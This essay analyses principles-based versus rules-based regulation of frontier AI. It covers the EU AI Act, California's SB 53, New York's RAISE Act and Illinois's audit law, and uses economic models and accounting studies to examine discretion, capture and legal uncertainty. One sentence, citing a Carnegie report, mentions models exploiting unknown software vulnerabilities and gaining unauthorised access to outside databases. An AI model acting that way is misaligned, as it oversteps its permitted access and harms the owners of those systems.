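# The hidden costs of flexible AI governance: discretion, capture and legal uncertainty

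## Rules, principles and the flexible regimes for frontier AI

Frontier AI systems are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Only a handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2024, the European Union and three American states have placed legal duties on such companies, and most of those duties are broad. For example, a developer has to assess and reduce serious risks, or publish a plan for managing them and follow it. Legislators mostly left regulators, courts and the developers themselves to decide how much testing is enough and how much risk is too much. Supporters of this flexible approach think legislators have little choice because the technology changes within months. Critics worry about who ends up deciding what the duties mean, and about whether a company can find out before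 it is fined.

Take a single duty and write it twice. Suppose a legislature wants frontier models to be safe when they reach the public. It could enact that "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure". Or it could order developers to evaluate each system for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and name the protocol they must follow. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, give both wordings as examples, in much that form. The order to test by a named protocol is a rule: somebody fixes its content before anyone acts. The duty to be safe and secure is a principle, a broad requirement whose content emerges only when people apply it. (American lawyers usually call a principle a "standard", which invites confusion with technical standards of the kind that engineers write.)

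Under the testing rule, policymakers make nearly all the decisions. They choose which capabilities count as dangerous and how to test for them before the developer starts work. The developer has to follow the protocol, and an inspector compares the developer's records with it. If the protocol misses the danger, the people who wrote it are at fault.

Under the principle, the developer's staff first choose which threats to take seriously, which tests to run and what result is good enough for release. A regulator then judges, case by case, whether those choices were consistent with the principle, and a court may disagree with both the developer and the regulator. The regulator therefore has a good deal of discretion, meaning legal freedom to choose what a requirement means, whom to pursue and what sanction to impose. Schuett and colleagues note that part of the responsibility also moves to the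 company, which can leave gaps in accountability when something goes wrong. They illustrate the difference between a rule and a principle by comparing a motorway where drivers must stay under 70 miles per hour with one where they must "drive at a reasonable speed".

Few real requirements are pure rules or pure principles. *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) gives the example of a stockbroker handling customers' orders. A regulator could require the firm to execute every order of under 10,000 securities within one business day. This bright-line rule is easy to apply, but a firm can bundle small orders together to escape it, and some customers would do better if the broker took longer. Bundling is an example of creative compliance, which means obeying the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. The regulator could instead require the firm to treat its customers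 fairly, which is much harder to evade but leaves open what fairness requires in a particular case. Or it could keep the one-day limit, define "customer" and "order", and list the circumstances in which the broker may take more time. This longer rule follows the purpose more closely than the limit alone, but it is harder to apply and its list will still have gaps.

Black concludes from this that precision increases certainty only up to a point, a view many lawyers resist. Beyond that point, more detail creates more gaps and contradictions, and firms become less sure what is required of them. A requirement is certain when the regulator, the firms and whichever tribunal makes the final decision understand it in the same way. The AI example supports this. Schuett and colleagues also offer a shorter version of their testing rule, which requires developers to evaluate a system for dangerous capabilities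 before release but names no protocol. An inspector could check that some evaluation took place, but someone would still have to decide what counts as dangerous and how thorough the testing must be. The shorter version is therefore somewhat closer to the principle than the longer one is.

A regime can also be vague in its legislation and more exact in the layers below. Schuett and colleagues distinguish legislation, the regulations that agencies issue under it, and voluntary technical standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Each layer normally adds detail to the one above. The balance between principles and rules can also change over time. American nuclear regulators began with specific requirements for power plants and moved towards principles from the 1990s, after the requirements had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident and had come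 to look needlessly burdensome. Schuett and colleagues expect AI law to move in the opposite direction, from principles to rules. They caution that nuclear regulators, unlike AI regulators, started out knowing more than the industry did, because the military had developed the technology.

### What the rulebook contains and how the regulator behaves

Black, a law professor at the London School of Economics, was writing about Britain's Financial Services Authority, then the best-known practitioner of principles-based regulation. Such regulation sets out what firms must do through principles more than detailed rules. Black found that people used the term to mean several different things, and distinguished between them.

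In formal principles-based regulation, the text of the rulebook contains broad, purposive requirements that readers treat as the fundamental obligations. Substantive principles-based regulation concerns how the regulator and firms behave. They regularly discuss what the requirements mean, firms take on more of the work of applying them, and officials look at outcomes and at the firm's own management systems. When something goes wrong, officials negotiate first and escalate only if that fails. Black called a regime that is both formal and substantive "full" principles-based regulation. It becomes "polycentric" when outsiders such as trade associations and consultants help develop the interpretation. *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation* (Black, 2010), a later restatement, lists the forms as formal, substantive, dyadic and polycentric.

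The way a rule is applied can differ from the way it is written. In 2004 the securities regulator of British Columbia rewrote the province's securities law around principles. The bill received Royal Assent, but no government brought it into force. The regulator instead put the principles-based approach into practice by changing how it monitored and enforced the old law. After the American energy company Enron collapsed, British accounting regulators escaped much of the political damage partly because they could present their approach as principles-based. Yet the legal scholar David Kershaw, whose analysis Black relies on, found that the relevant British and American provisions were almost identical; the difference was in how people applied them.

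Even the Financial Services Authority, which had eleven Principles for Businesses, kept a handbook of several thousand pages. Black thinks it is right to combine detailed rules, where they help, with principles that catch anyone who exploits gaps in the rules.

A firm that has to work out for itself what a principle requires faces what Black calls interpretive risk, the risk that the final decision-maker will read the principle differently. If officials punish every misreading, firms will demand detailed instructions until they get them, and those instructions will replace the principle in practice. So nobody can tell how flexible an AI statute is from its text alone, because that also depends on how officials use their discretion in enforcing it. These laws are so new that there is little enforcement to observe yet.

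### The case for starting with principles

Schuett and colleagues make the fullest argument for flexibility in frontier AI law. Most of them worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Oxford. Their proposal is considerably more demanding than light-touch regulation. They argue that governments should begin by requiring developers to meet high-level principles, such as reducing the risks from their systems to an acceptable level. A few requirements could be rules from the start, such as which categories of information developers must report about their models. Most requirements should stay abstract for now, even in voluntary standards.

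In exchange for that latitude, regulators and independent third parties would closely monitor how developers comply. Regulators would need powers to demand information and to investigate. They might require a safety case before each deployment, meaning a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Some officials might work permanently in the developers' offices. Regulators would also need to be able to correct inadequate practices, and Schuett and colleagues accept that this requires considerable discretion. Outside evaluators would test models for dangerous capabilities and audit whether companies had followed their own policies.

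The remaining recommendation is to urgently build up regulators' capacity until they can judge a safety case without outside help. As best practice emerges and officials learn, the regime should become more rule-based. All of this would apply only to developers of frontier systems, since most AI poses smaller and more familiar risks.

Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind the argument, including that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, and that many safety practices are immature. For instance, companies' safety policies rely heavily on evaluations for dangerous capabilities, but the field has no settled best practice for running them. A legislature that wrote this year's tests into law might hold back useful products and still miss the danger.

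Schuett and colleagues assume that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices, because they employ many of the leading researchers, pay far better than other research institutions and can give their staff unrestricted access to the models. Companies have a reason to look for better methods when they are regulated by principles, but not when they must follow a fixed procedure. The paper also assumes that regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information, but that they are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Judging a proposed safeguard is easier than devising one, and officials can consult independent experts when they lack the knowledge themselves.

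Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest. Competition pushes companies to spend too little on safety, while much of the harm from an accident would fall on other people. They acknowledge that distrust of the companies could favour rules, because a company will read a principle to suit itself, but could equally favour principles, because a company will game a rule. In either case, distrust calls for close oversight. Finally, they assume that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty. There are few of them, and they have millions of customers and valuations in the billions, so they should be able to survive an unclear duty that might put a small firm out of business.

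Events have, if anything, strengthened the first of these assumptions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers may entrench policies that do not work if they act early, but leave society exposed if they wait. The report describes how recently hypothetical risks have now been documented, with models finding and exploiting unknown software vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorised access to outside databases. A list of mandatory safeguards from 2024 could easily have overlooked some of these risks, whereas a duty to keep risk acceptable covers them without amendment.

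The proposal probably depends most on the assumption that officials can recognise an inadequate safety case, even if they could not have written the rules themselves. If they cannot, a developer's own reading of the principle will tend to stand, and the regime comes close to the self-regulation it was meant to replace. Schuett and colleagues offer little evidence for this assumption beyond the general observation that judging is easier than specifying. That is plausible in many fields but less obviously so here, because assessing a claim about a model's dangerous capabilities may take much the same access and skill as producing it. Schuett and colleagues would also give regulators wide discretion at the outset, when they acknowledge that regulators know least, and they expect the expertise to follow. A government that enacts the principles but neglects the rest of the package has not adopted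 their recommendation.

Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that a more rule-heavy approach might be preferable if one or more of their assumptions fails. Policymakers could then specify permitted training procedures, list capabilities that no model may have, or cap the computing power used in training. They would lean towards rules if adequate safety measures already existed and officials could describe them in words, if academics or others could innovate on safety about as well as the companies, and if legal certainty were a key aim of policy. Schuett and colleagues judged that these conditions did not hold, but expected that some of them might later.

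### Who decides under the laws now in force

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to a set of principles backed by a public regulator. Its heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", a status the Act presumes once the computation used in training passes a set threshold. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act sets no numerical limit on systemic risk and lists no tests that a model must pass.

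Much of the detail is in a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which independent experts drafted in consultation with developers, academics and civil society groups. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to write a safety framework setting out how they will assess and limit severe risks from their models. They define tiers of risk, explain which they would accept and why, and report to the AI Office on each model. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that signs can rely on the Code to show that it meets its duties until formal European standards exist, while a company that doesn't sign has to show that its own methods are adequate. Discretion under the Act is therefore shared among several parties, which fits Black's term "polycentric" fairly well. Legislators wrote the principle, experts and those they consulted developed it, each developer proposes its own limits,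 and the AI Office, which enforces the duties, can disagree.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, centres on safety frameworks that developers write themselves. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Center Forward (2026), a policy group, the Act requires developers of advanced models to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures and to report incidents, and it protects employees who raise the alarm. The largest developers must also write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must cover subjects including how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, what it does when a model reaches one, and how it secures the model against theft. The Act defines catastrophic risk by reference to a single incident that causes more than fifty deaths or serious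 injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, but it does not dictate where the thresholds go or which safeguards suffice.

The result is an odd hybrid, because each company writes the commitments that bind it. Once published, these commitments work somewhat like rules, since they can be read before anyone acts and the state's attorney general can seek penalties for breaking them. Carnegie's report describes the design as trusting companies to devise and disclose their risk management while giving public bodies the power to verify what they claim. It also points to choices California still has to make in implementing the law, including which companies it covers, how detailed the frameworks have to be and how officials should sort through incident reports. The level of detail matters because vague commitments leave a company a lot of room and give an enforcer little to check.

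New York and Illinois have since built on the Californian model. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes all three states' laws as overseeing frontier AI through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bailey defends this shared design with an argument similar to that of Schuett and colleagues, that mandated transparency is the right place to start when the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

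New York nearly took a different course. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited developers from deploying a model that "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". This was a principle in the full sense, and the state rather than the company would have judged what was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed a rewrite. *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, a report by the AI news outlet Transformer, found no such prohibition in the new text, which would require large developers to publish and review their safety standards and test results but would not stop them from releasing a model that failed the tests. Hochul signed the Act on 19 December 2025 with amendments that, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2026), brought it closer to California's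 law, though some differences remained that companies would have to watch. The outcome was, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) said in welcoming it, harmonisation in place of a patchwork. The rewrite also took a broad judgement about acceptable risk away from the state, which removed some of the uncertainty that such a judgement brings.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the legislature passed in May 2026 and Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July, puts more weight on checking. It requires large AI companies to write frameworks for reducing risk and, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026), to undergo independent audits every year. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center reads the three state statutes as what appears to be a deliberately coordinated set, in which California supplies the transparency duties,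 New York adds an oversight office and Illinois adds the audit. On this reading, they move American regulation towards something comparable to the EU's Act. The audit also adds another interpreter, since an auditor examining a loosely worded framework must first decide what it commits the company to. However, *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares the state bills with foreign approaches up to June 2026 and finds that governments still disagree on key definitions and on scope.

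Britain has spread the discretion more widely than any of these. Its government issued a white paper in 2023 with five principles, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the means to contest a decision. Instead of passing a general AI statute, it left existing regulators to apply the principles in their own fields, using the powers they already have. The medicines regulator, for example, handles AI in medical devices, and the financial regulators handle AI in banks. This makes good sense for a product with a definite use, but a frontier model has thousands of uses, and its developer may not fall within any single regulator's field. The government also set up an AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, to test frontier models. It has more relevant technical expertise than the regulators, but it has no legal power to order a company to change a model.

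Under all these arrangements, some time passes between when a duty is enacted and when anyone knows with authority what it requires. The main objections to flexible governance concern this period. Firms may face legal uncertainty, meaning that they cannot predict whether their conduct will be found lawful, and may respond by doing too much or too little. Officials may use their discretion unevenly or bring a case without warning, which raises the problem of fair notice, the legal requirement that people can know what the law forbids before the state punishes them for it. The industry may also use its influence to shift the meaning of the duties in favour of its own interests over the public's, which scholars of regulation call capture.

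## How unclear requirements change what firms do

A company required to reduce risk to an acceptable level must set its safety budget long before any regulator or court defines "acceptable". Economists who study law studied this problem in the 1980s, with polluters and careless railways in mind. They found that an unclear duty can lead a firm to spend far more on safety than the legislature wanted, or to give up and spend nothing.

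### Who pays to work out what the law requires

Legislatures could avoid the problem by writing rules, but rules are expensive to write well. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) works out when the expense is worthwhile by comparing the cost of settling what a requirement means before people act with the cost of settling it afterwards. Rules typically cost more to create, but principles cost more to use, because each person subject to one has to work out what it means for their own plans, often with a lawyer's help, and a judge or official has to work it out again later.

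The choice between a specific rule and a broad duty depends heavily on how often similar cases come up, because a rule costs more to write but saves a little money each time someone applies it. Suppose a testing rule for AI models costs $10 million more to write than a broad duty of care, because officials must first commission research, and saves $50,000 per decision in legal advice and disputes. The rule pays for itself after 200 decisions. Drivers on a busy motorway make that many decisions about speed within minutes. If developers release five frontier models a year, the rule takes forty years to pay for itself, and officials would have to rewrite it many times before then.

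Frontier AI therefore suits principles if frequency is the only consideration. A handful of companies make a few large decisions each year, and each model differs somewhat from the last. Some duties, such as filing an incident report, do recur in much the same form. For these, Kaplow's reasoning supports the suggestion by Schuett and colleagues that reporting requirements could be rules from the start.

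The effect of unclear requirements also depends on how much harm is at stake. Kaplow also argues that when people can cheaply find out how a rule applies to their plans, they are more likely to comply with it than with a principle whose content is decided later. Failure to comply matters far more when a model might help someone make a biological weapon than when the worst result is a late tax return, because a court that later finds the safeguards inadequate can punish the developer but cannot undo the harm. The extra $10 million in the example above would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a billion-dollar accident by one percentage point.

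High stakes also give companies a reason to study a principle closely, though, and large AI developers can afford good lawyers. Officials can only pay for research that somebody is able to do. If nobody yet knows which tests reveal a dangerous capability, spending more on drafting will make the rule longer without making it more protective. This lack of knowledge seems a stronger reason to start with principles than the small number of cases.

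Legislators and standard-setters may not weigh these costs as Kaplow recommends. Donelson, McInnis and Mergenthaler (2016), in *Explaining Rules‐Based Characteristics in U.S. GAAP*, asked why some American accounting standards contain more detailed rules than others. The best predictors were litigation risk and the complexity of the subject. Donelson and colleagues found more limited evidence that standards for frequent transactions contain more detailed rules, and they caution that their results are descriptive, since market and political forces shape the standards. Still, the pattern suggests that detailed rules tend to appear where companies and their auditors fear being sued.

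### A firm guessing where the line will fall

Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission's economics bureau, looked at the problem from the firm's side. In their model a firm chooses how to behave first and learns where the legal line was afterwards. They measure the firm's harmful activity, but the logic is the same for spending on safety. With a fixed penalty, the firm picks the level of spending x that minimises

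x + D(1 − F(x))

where D is the penalty and F(x) is the chance that the authorities will judge x to be enough. The first term is what the firm spends. The second is the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

Suppose a firm faces a $40 million penalty for spending too little on safety. If a clear rule requires $10 million, the firm spends exactly that, because spending less would trigger the penalty and spending more would gain it nothing. Now suppose the law requires "adequate" spending instead. The firm believes the amount the authorities will require follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a mean of $10 million and a standard deviation of $2 million, so it expects the requirement to fall between $8 million and $12 million about two-thirds of the time.

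A firm that still spends $10 million has an even chance of paying the penalty. Spending another $1 million cuts that chance by about 19 percentage points, which saves $7.7 million in expected penalties. The firm therefore keeps spending until an extra dollar saves only a dollar in expected penalties, at about $14.1 million. At that point it has a 2% chance of a penalty and a safety margin of roughly 40% over what the authorities will require on average.

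If the standard deviation is $20 million instead, the same calculation leads the firm to spend nothing and accept a 69% chance of a penalty. The requirement is so uncertain that an extra million dollars cuts the chance of a penalty by at most two percentage points, which is worth only about $800,000. The table shows the results for different levels of uncertainty, with the penalty and the average requirement unchanged.

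| Standard deviation ($m) | Safety spending ($m) | Chance of a penalty | Spending plus expected penalty ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clear rule) | 10.0 | 0% | 10.0 |
| 2 | 14.1 | 2% | 14.9 |
| 5 | 17.6 | 6% | 20.2 |
| 10 | 19.7 | 17% | 26.3 |
| 15 | 15.3 | 36% | 29.8 |
| 20 | 0 | 69% | 27.7 |

Spending peaks at nearly twice the average requirement. It then declines, and just beyond a standard deviation of 15 it drops from about $15 million to nothing, because the firm does better by giving up altogether than by cutting back further. (The last row owes something to the shape of the curve. With so wide a spread, the firm thinks there is nearly a one-in-three chance that spending nothing will turn out to be enough.)

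Uncertainty can change how much a firm spends on compliance even when the authorities are as likely to ask for too little as for too much. Errors balance in this way in every row of the table, yet the firm's spending ranges from zero to almost $20 million. Calfee and Craswell prove the general point and trace it to two opposing incentives. A chance of escaping the penalty whatever the firm does makes care less worthwhile, but if each extra bit of care also improves the odds of escaping, the firm has a reason to take more. They also show that a risk-averse firm leans further towards over-compliance.

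In the example, over-compliance means spending more than the average requirement, which may or may not be too much for society. If officials have underestimated the danger, or if an accident would cost the public far more than $40 million, everyone else may want companies to keep a wide safety margin. But over-compliance also leads companies to delay or withhold useful products.

### Penalties, firm size and the appeal of clear rules

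When the expected penalty is smaller, deterrence fails at a lower level of uncertainty. If the company thinks the authorities will detect only half of all breaches, the $40 million penalty works like one of $20 million, and spending collapses at a standard deviation of about 6 instead of 15. Two companies can therefore respond to the same vague duty in opposite ways. At a standard deviation of 10, a firm with $40 million at stake spends $19.7 million, while a firm with $20 million at stake spends nothing. The second firm might be smaller, with a fine based on its turnover, or it might have few assets left for the authorities to take.

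Raising the fine is an obvious remedy, but it is imprecise. At a standard deviation of 20, doubling the penalty to $80 million raises the firm's spending from nothing to about $29 million, nearly three times the average requirement. Calfee and Craswell warn against the traditional advice to raise fines in proportion to the chance of escaping them, because this can overshoot badly when the firm's own care affects that chance. They consider moving the official target instead. In the example with a standard deviation of 2, a regulator that wanted the firm to spend $10 million would have to set the average requirement at about $6 million. But they admit that very little is known about how a change of wording affects court decisions, which makes such fine adjustment hard to imagine in practice.

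The effect of unclear requirements also depends on how penalties are set. A fixed penalty treats a firm that narrowly missed the standard like one that ignored it, so a safety margin is very valuable. Calfee and Craswell compare this with a system in which a violator pays only for the harm beyond what a compliant firm would have caused. A narrow miss then costs almost nothing, so the margin loses its value and uncertainty leads only to under-compliance. California's SB 53 seems closer to this second system because it scales its civil penalty to the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is tiny compared with the budgets of the companies the law covers. If the model is a fair guide, vague wording in SB 53 is more likely to lead developers to take too little care than too much, unless they worry about something other than the fine.

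Uncertainty also costs the firm money even when the firm responds as well as it can. With a standard deviation of 2, its spending and expected penalty total $14.9 million, compared with $10 million under the clear rule. It would therefore prefer a clear rule that demanded $14 million to a vague duty averaging $10 million. Baker and Raskolnikov observe in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that large, well-advised corporations behave similarly, lobbying agencies to clarify vague requirements and accepting less favourable rules provided they are clear.

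Their explanation centres on how regulators choose their cases. As the summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017) puts it, regulators with limited resources may pursue the worst violations because these are easier to prove or bring in larger sums. A firm gains nothing from having exceeded the requirement by a wide margin, but it suffers more if it turns out to have fallen a long way short. More uncertainty makes both outcomes likelier, and only the bad one changes what the firm pays. An AI company that asks for legal certainty may thus be sincere, and need not be asking for weaker duties. (It would presumably take a clear and lenient rule even more happily.)

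### What the model leaves out

The formula includes only the penalty, but an AI developer publicly found to have released a dangerous model could also lose customers and staff, and might face tougher legislation. These losses have the same effect as a larger D, and may well exceed any fine. But reputation depends on what customers can see, so a developer might protect it by spending on impressive documents and leaving less visible work undone. A single number for "safety spending" doesn't show how the money is divided between the two.

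Insurance that covers damages reduces a firm's loss and so weakens its reason to take care. But an insurer with its own money at risk may require specific precautions before it offers cover. The firm is then subject to something close to a private rule in place of the public principle.

The model also describes a single decision, whereas frontier developers deal with the same few officials repeatedly. Developers can ask questions, watch what happens to competitors and adjust. If officials answer candidly, the range of possible outcomes should narrow with each round. Repeated dealings also give companies a chance to influence what the rules require. The firm in Calfee and Craswell's model takes the odds as given, but real firms can lobby, help draft guidance or settle on a common practice with their rivals. When the law requires "reasonable" care, officials often look at what the rest of the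 industry does, so if every developer cut its testing at the same time, the expected requirement might fall too.

In experimental surveys of several hundred students in Israel and the United States, people deciding whether to comply treated the chance of detection differently from the chance that the conduct was unlawful. Economists usually multiply the two and treat the result as one probability, as the example above did with undetected breaches. People may treat them differently because someone who knows a practice is illegal and hopes to get away with it has to see themselves as a lawbreaker, while a manager under a vague duty can sincerely believe that whatever the company already does is reasonable.

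### Evidence from accounting

Accounting offers some of the most direct tests, many of them about leases, because standard-setters have written the same requirement in both precise and imprecise forms. A company that leases a machine for most of its working life has, in economic terms, borrowed money to buy it. Companies often prefer to treat the deal as a rental, which keeps the debt off the balance sheet. *How Principles-Based Accounting Standards Impact Litigation* (Lim and Cheng, 2016) explains that the older American standard required a company to record the asset and the debt if the lease lasted for 75% or more of the machine's expected life. A less precise version asks whether the lease covers the "major part" of that life. Under the 75% rule, a company that wants to hide the debt can sign a lease for 74% of the machine's life, but the less precise version gives it no such number to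 stay under.

Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, ran two experiments in which chief financial officers decided how to report a lease. Some worked under a more precise standard and others under a less precise one. The researchers also varied whether the company had a strong or weak audit committee, the group of directors who oversee its accounts. Nearly 100 executives took part, by Lim and Cheng's count.

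Executives who had the imprecise standard were less likely to report aggressively, that is, to keep the debt off the balance sheet. They also agreed with one another more, which counts against the common complaint that vague requirements lead to inconsistent conduct. Presumably some executives exploited the precise standard's bright line and others didn't, whereas the imprecise standard made most of them careful. A strong audit committee restrained executives who had the precise standard but made no difference to those who had the imprecise one.

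The executives said they feared being second-guessed. Hunter, Rose and colleagues explain in *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting* that an executive who stays on the right side of a numerical line can easily defend an aggressive choice to auditors and regulators, while one who relies on a favourable reading of "major part" has to argue for it. This corresponds to the upper rows of the table, where a moderately uncertain firm keeps well clear of possible violations. The effect therefore depends on someone being there to question the executives' decisions. American finance chiefs expect scrutiny from auditors, a securities regulator and shareholders' lawyers, but AI developers have much less experience of it.

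Hunter and colleagues then found that the result can reverse. They gave a similar lease case to 135 experienced preparers of accounts, more than half of them chief financial officers, and varied the wording of the standard and the executives' pay. Some participants had company stock they could sell at any time, while others had to hold theirs for five years. Participants with short-term incentives again reported more cautiously under the imprecise standard, but those with long-term incentives reported more cautiously under the precise one. Hunter and colleagues had expected long-term pay to shift executives' attention from the regulator to the company's own goals, so that they would be less afraid of an imprecise standard.

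It is unclear which group AI company leaders resemble. Competition to release the next model seems to put them under short-term pressure, but many founders hold large stakes and talk about where their company will be in a decade. If their long-term ambitions matter more to them than this year's regulatory trouble, the finding by Agoglia and colleagues is not very reassuring.

Hunter and colleagues also describe an experiment by Peytcheva (2018) that did not involve accounting. Participants had to classify the well-known picture that can look like either a duck or a rabbit, and they earned more if they called it a rabbit. Whether their instructions were rule-like or principle-like made no difference when the picture was fairly clear, but when it was ambiguous, fewer of those with principle-like instructions called it a rabbit. Evidence about the dangers of an AI model is often ambiguous too,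 so this result is mildly encouraging for principles, though classifying a picture is very different from making a release decision worth billions.

Outside the laboratory the results are mixed. Lim and Cheng report a study by Collins and colleagues of large companies' leases from 2007 to 2009, in which companies under the American rules kept more leases off the balance sheet than comparable companies under the more principles-based international standards. But *The standard-setters' toolkit* studied Australia's and Britain's switch from national to international standards and found that neither dropping the numerical tests nor explicitly requiring companies to apply a principle materially increased the reporting of lease debt. The second study seems a better test of wording, since comparisons across countries also pick up differences in enforcement and business habits. It suggests that companies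 may not change their behavior much when little besides the wording of the standards changes.

Findings on broader measures of accounting quality are also mixed. Lim and Cheng describe a study of American companies by Folsom and colleagues, which found that firms relying more on principles-based standards reported earnings that better predicted their future cash flows. They also cite Ahmed, Neel and Wang, who compared companies in 20 countries that adopted the international standards in 2005 with companies in countries that did not. After the change, the adopters smoothed their earnings more and were slower to report losses. Some firms seem to use latitude to inform investors and others to make their results look better, and the wording of the standard does not determine which they do.

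### Do vague requirements bring more lawsuits?

Part of the caution in these experiments came from fear of litigation, so it matters whether that fear is justified. Detailed rules might protect companies by letting them show that they complied, or they might help plaintiffs by giving them a "roadmap" of violations to look for. Donelson, McInnis and Mergenthaler tested both ideas in *Rules-Based Accounting Standards and Litigation*, using American securities class actions, in which shareholders sue a company together. According to Lim and Cheng, the data covered suits filed between 1996 and 2005 that alleged accounting violations.

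Rules-based standards were associated with fewer lawsuits but had no detectable association with how the suits ended. Plaintiffs more often challenged accounting in areas governed by principles, and Lim and Cheng suggest that this may be partly because a company that breaks a complicated rule can plead an innocent mistake. On this evidence, a principle exposes a firm to more disputes without making it more likely to lose them. But even a dispute the firm wins is expensive. Lim and Cheng found that accounting cases filed from 2000 to 2015 took an average of 1,010 days to settle or be dismissed, compared with 768 days for other securities class actions.

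Jurors may even be more lenient towards auditors when a standard is imprecise. In an experiment by Kadous and Mercer, which Lim and Cheng also review, mock juries considered an auditor who had approved aggressive accounting. Most juries found against the auditor when the accounting violated a precise standard, but in the auditor's favour when the standard was imprecise. If plaintiffs' lawyers expected verdicts like these, they would bring fewer cases over imprecise standards, so the higher number of suits over principles is a little puzzling. Perhaps jurors do not extend this leniency to the companies themselves, which the experiment did not examine.

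Rules that require judgement do not always attract lawsuits. Fair value accounting requires companies to estimate what an asset would sell for today, and the estimate can be very uncertain when few people trade the asset. Yet Ashraf, Donelson and colleagues found in *Fair Value Accounting Standards and Securities Litigation* that it carries relatively low litigation risk.

These findings apply only partly to AI law. A public enforcer such as California's attorney general will choose cases differently from law firms that earn a share of the settlement. The accounting research is most relevant to the suits that shareholders or injured people might bring after an AI accident. In those suits, a developer's departure from its own published framework would be obvious evidence to cite.

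### Caution, imitation and learning

To describe this cautious response in financial regulation, Black borrows the term "principles paradox" from Steven Schwarcz, a law professor at Duke University. Principles are supposed to leave firms free to find new ways of complying, but firms that cannot tell what enforcers will accept may become quite conservative and stick to methods that have already passed inspection. Black adds that a flexible regime gives compliance departments more to do, which can strengthen the good ones and overload the rest. Research on financial institutions suggested that these departments were the least developed part of firms' internal controls.

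For frontier AI, this may keep principles from encouraging better safety practices, as Schuett and colleagues hope they will. A developer worried about being second-guessed might instead copy the most widely accepted framework and run the same tests as everyone else. That would be legally cautious, and it might well be safer than doing nothing, but if the usual tests miss a danger, every company using them will miss it. The same worry would lead a firm to put its extra safety effort into the measures an official is most likely to recognise, which are not always the ones that reduce risk the most.

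The EU's AI Act already shows some signs of this problem. Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, cite a growing number of studies and surveys that link legal uncertainty to hesitant investment, uneven readiness to comply and fragmented risk management. Uneven readiness is roughly what the model predicts for firms with different amounts at stake. Hesitation is harder to interpret, because a company may be holding back an unsafe product or a good one.

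The burden is probably heavier for small companies. A start-up and a large company need much the same legal analysis to understand a duty, but the large company can spread the cost over far more revenue. The AI Act makes some allowance for this through special measures for small and medium-sized firms. Confining the duties to frontier developers, as Schuett and colleagues propose, avoids most of the difficulty. It helps less with new companies trying to become frontier developers, because they would face the uncertainty before they had the income to deal with it.

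Deckenbrunnen and colleagues argue that nobody can eliminate the uncertainty in advance and that some of it is necessary for learning, so they do not conclude that legislators should remove it as fast as possible. Their title refers to "Coleman's bathtub", a diagram from the sociologist James Coleman that links changes in a whole society to the choices of individuals within it. In their version, the European Commission puts pressure on the companies that build and use AI systems, which have to turn abstract duties into software and tests. Standards bodies and regulators then pass evidence about what worked back up to the Commission, so that it can adjust the law.

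Deckenbrunnen and colleagues argue that vague wording is useful because it forces engineers, lawyers and officials to debate what a requirement means in practice, which brings out knowledge that no legislator had at the start. In their view, if officials fix the tests too early, they end this debate and the learning that comes from it. They put particular hope in regulatory sandboxes, supervised settings in which a company can try out a system and hear the regulator's reaction straight away. They still regard legal certainty as the long-term aim.

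In *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design*, Muchmore (2016) gives another reason for tolerating vague law. Muchmore argues that uncertainty about the law is less of a problem than people usually think, because uncertainty about the facts and about how the law applies to them is everywhere. For example, even if a rule banned AI models above an exact score on a test of biological knowledge, a developer would still be unsure what score its next model would get and whether the test had measured the right thing.

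The learning argument holds only "within reasonable bounds", as Deckenbrunnen and colleagues say themselves, but they do not specify those bounds. Calfee and Craswell's model suggests one limit. Companies learn by trying to comply, so nobody learns from a duty so vague that companies give up. Another limit is fairness between firms. The first company to test a doubtful reading risks a penalty, while its competitors learn from the result without taking that risk, so each firm would rather wait for another to go first. Officials can make going first more attractive by promising not to punish an honest attempt, or by creating a safe harbour, a described course of conduct that the law treats as compliant.

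Much therefore depends on whether companies can speak freely to the officials who supervise them. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues note that, besides enforcing the Act, the AI Office helps companies interpret it and reports to the Commission on how it is working. A developer that tells the Office about a weakness in its testing provides the kind of evidence that regulatory learning needs, but also gives that evidence to the body that can fine it.

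## What regulators do with discretion: evidence from inspections and bank supervision

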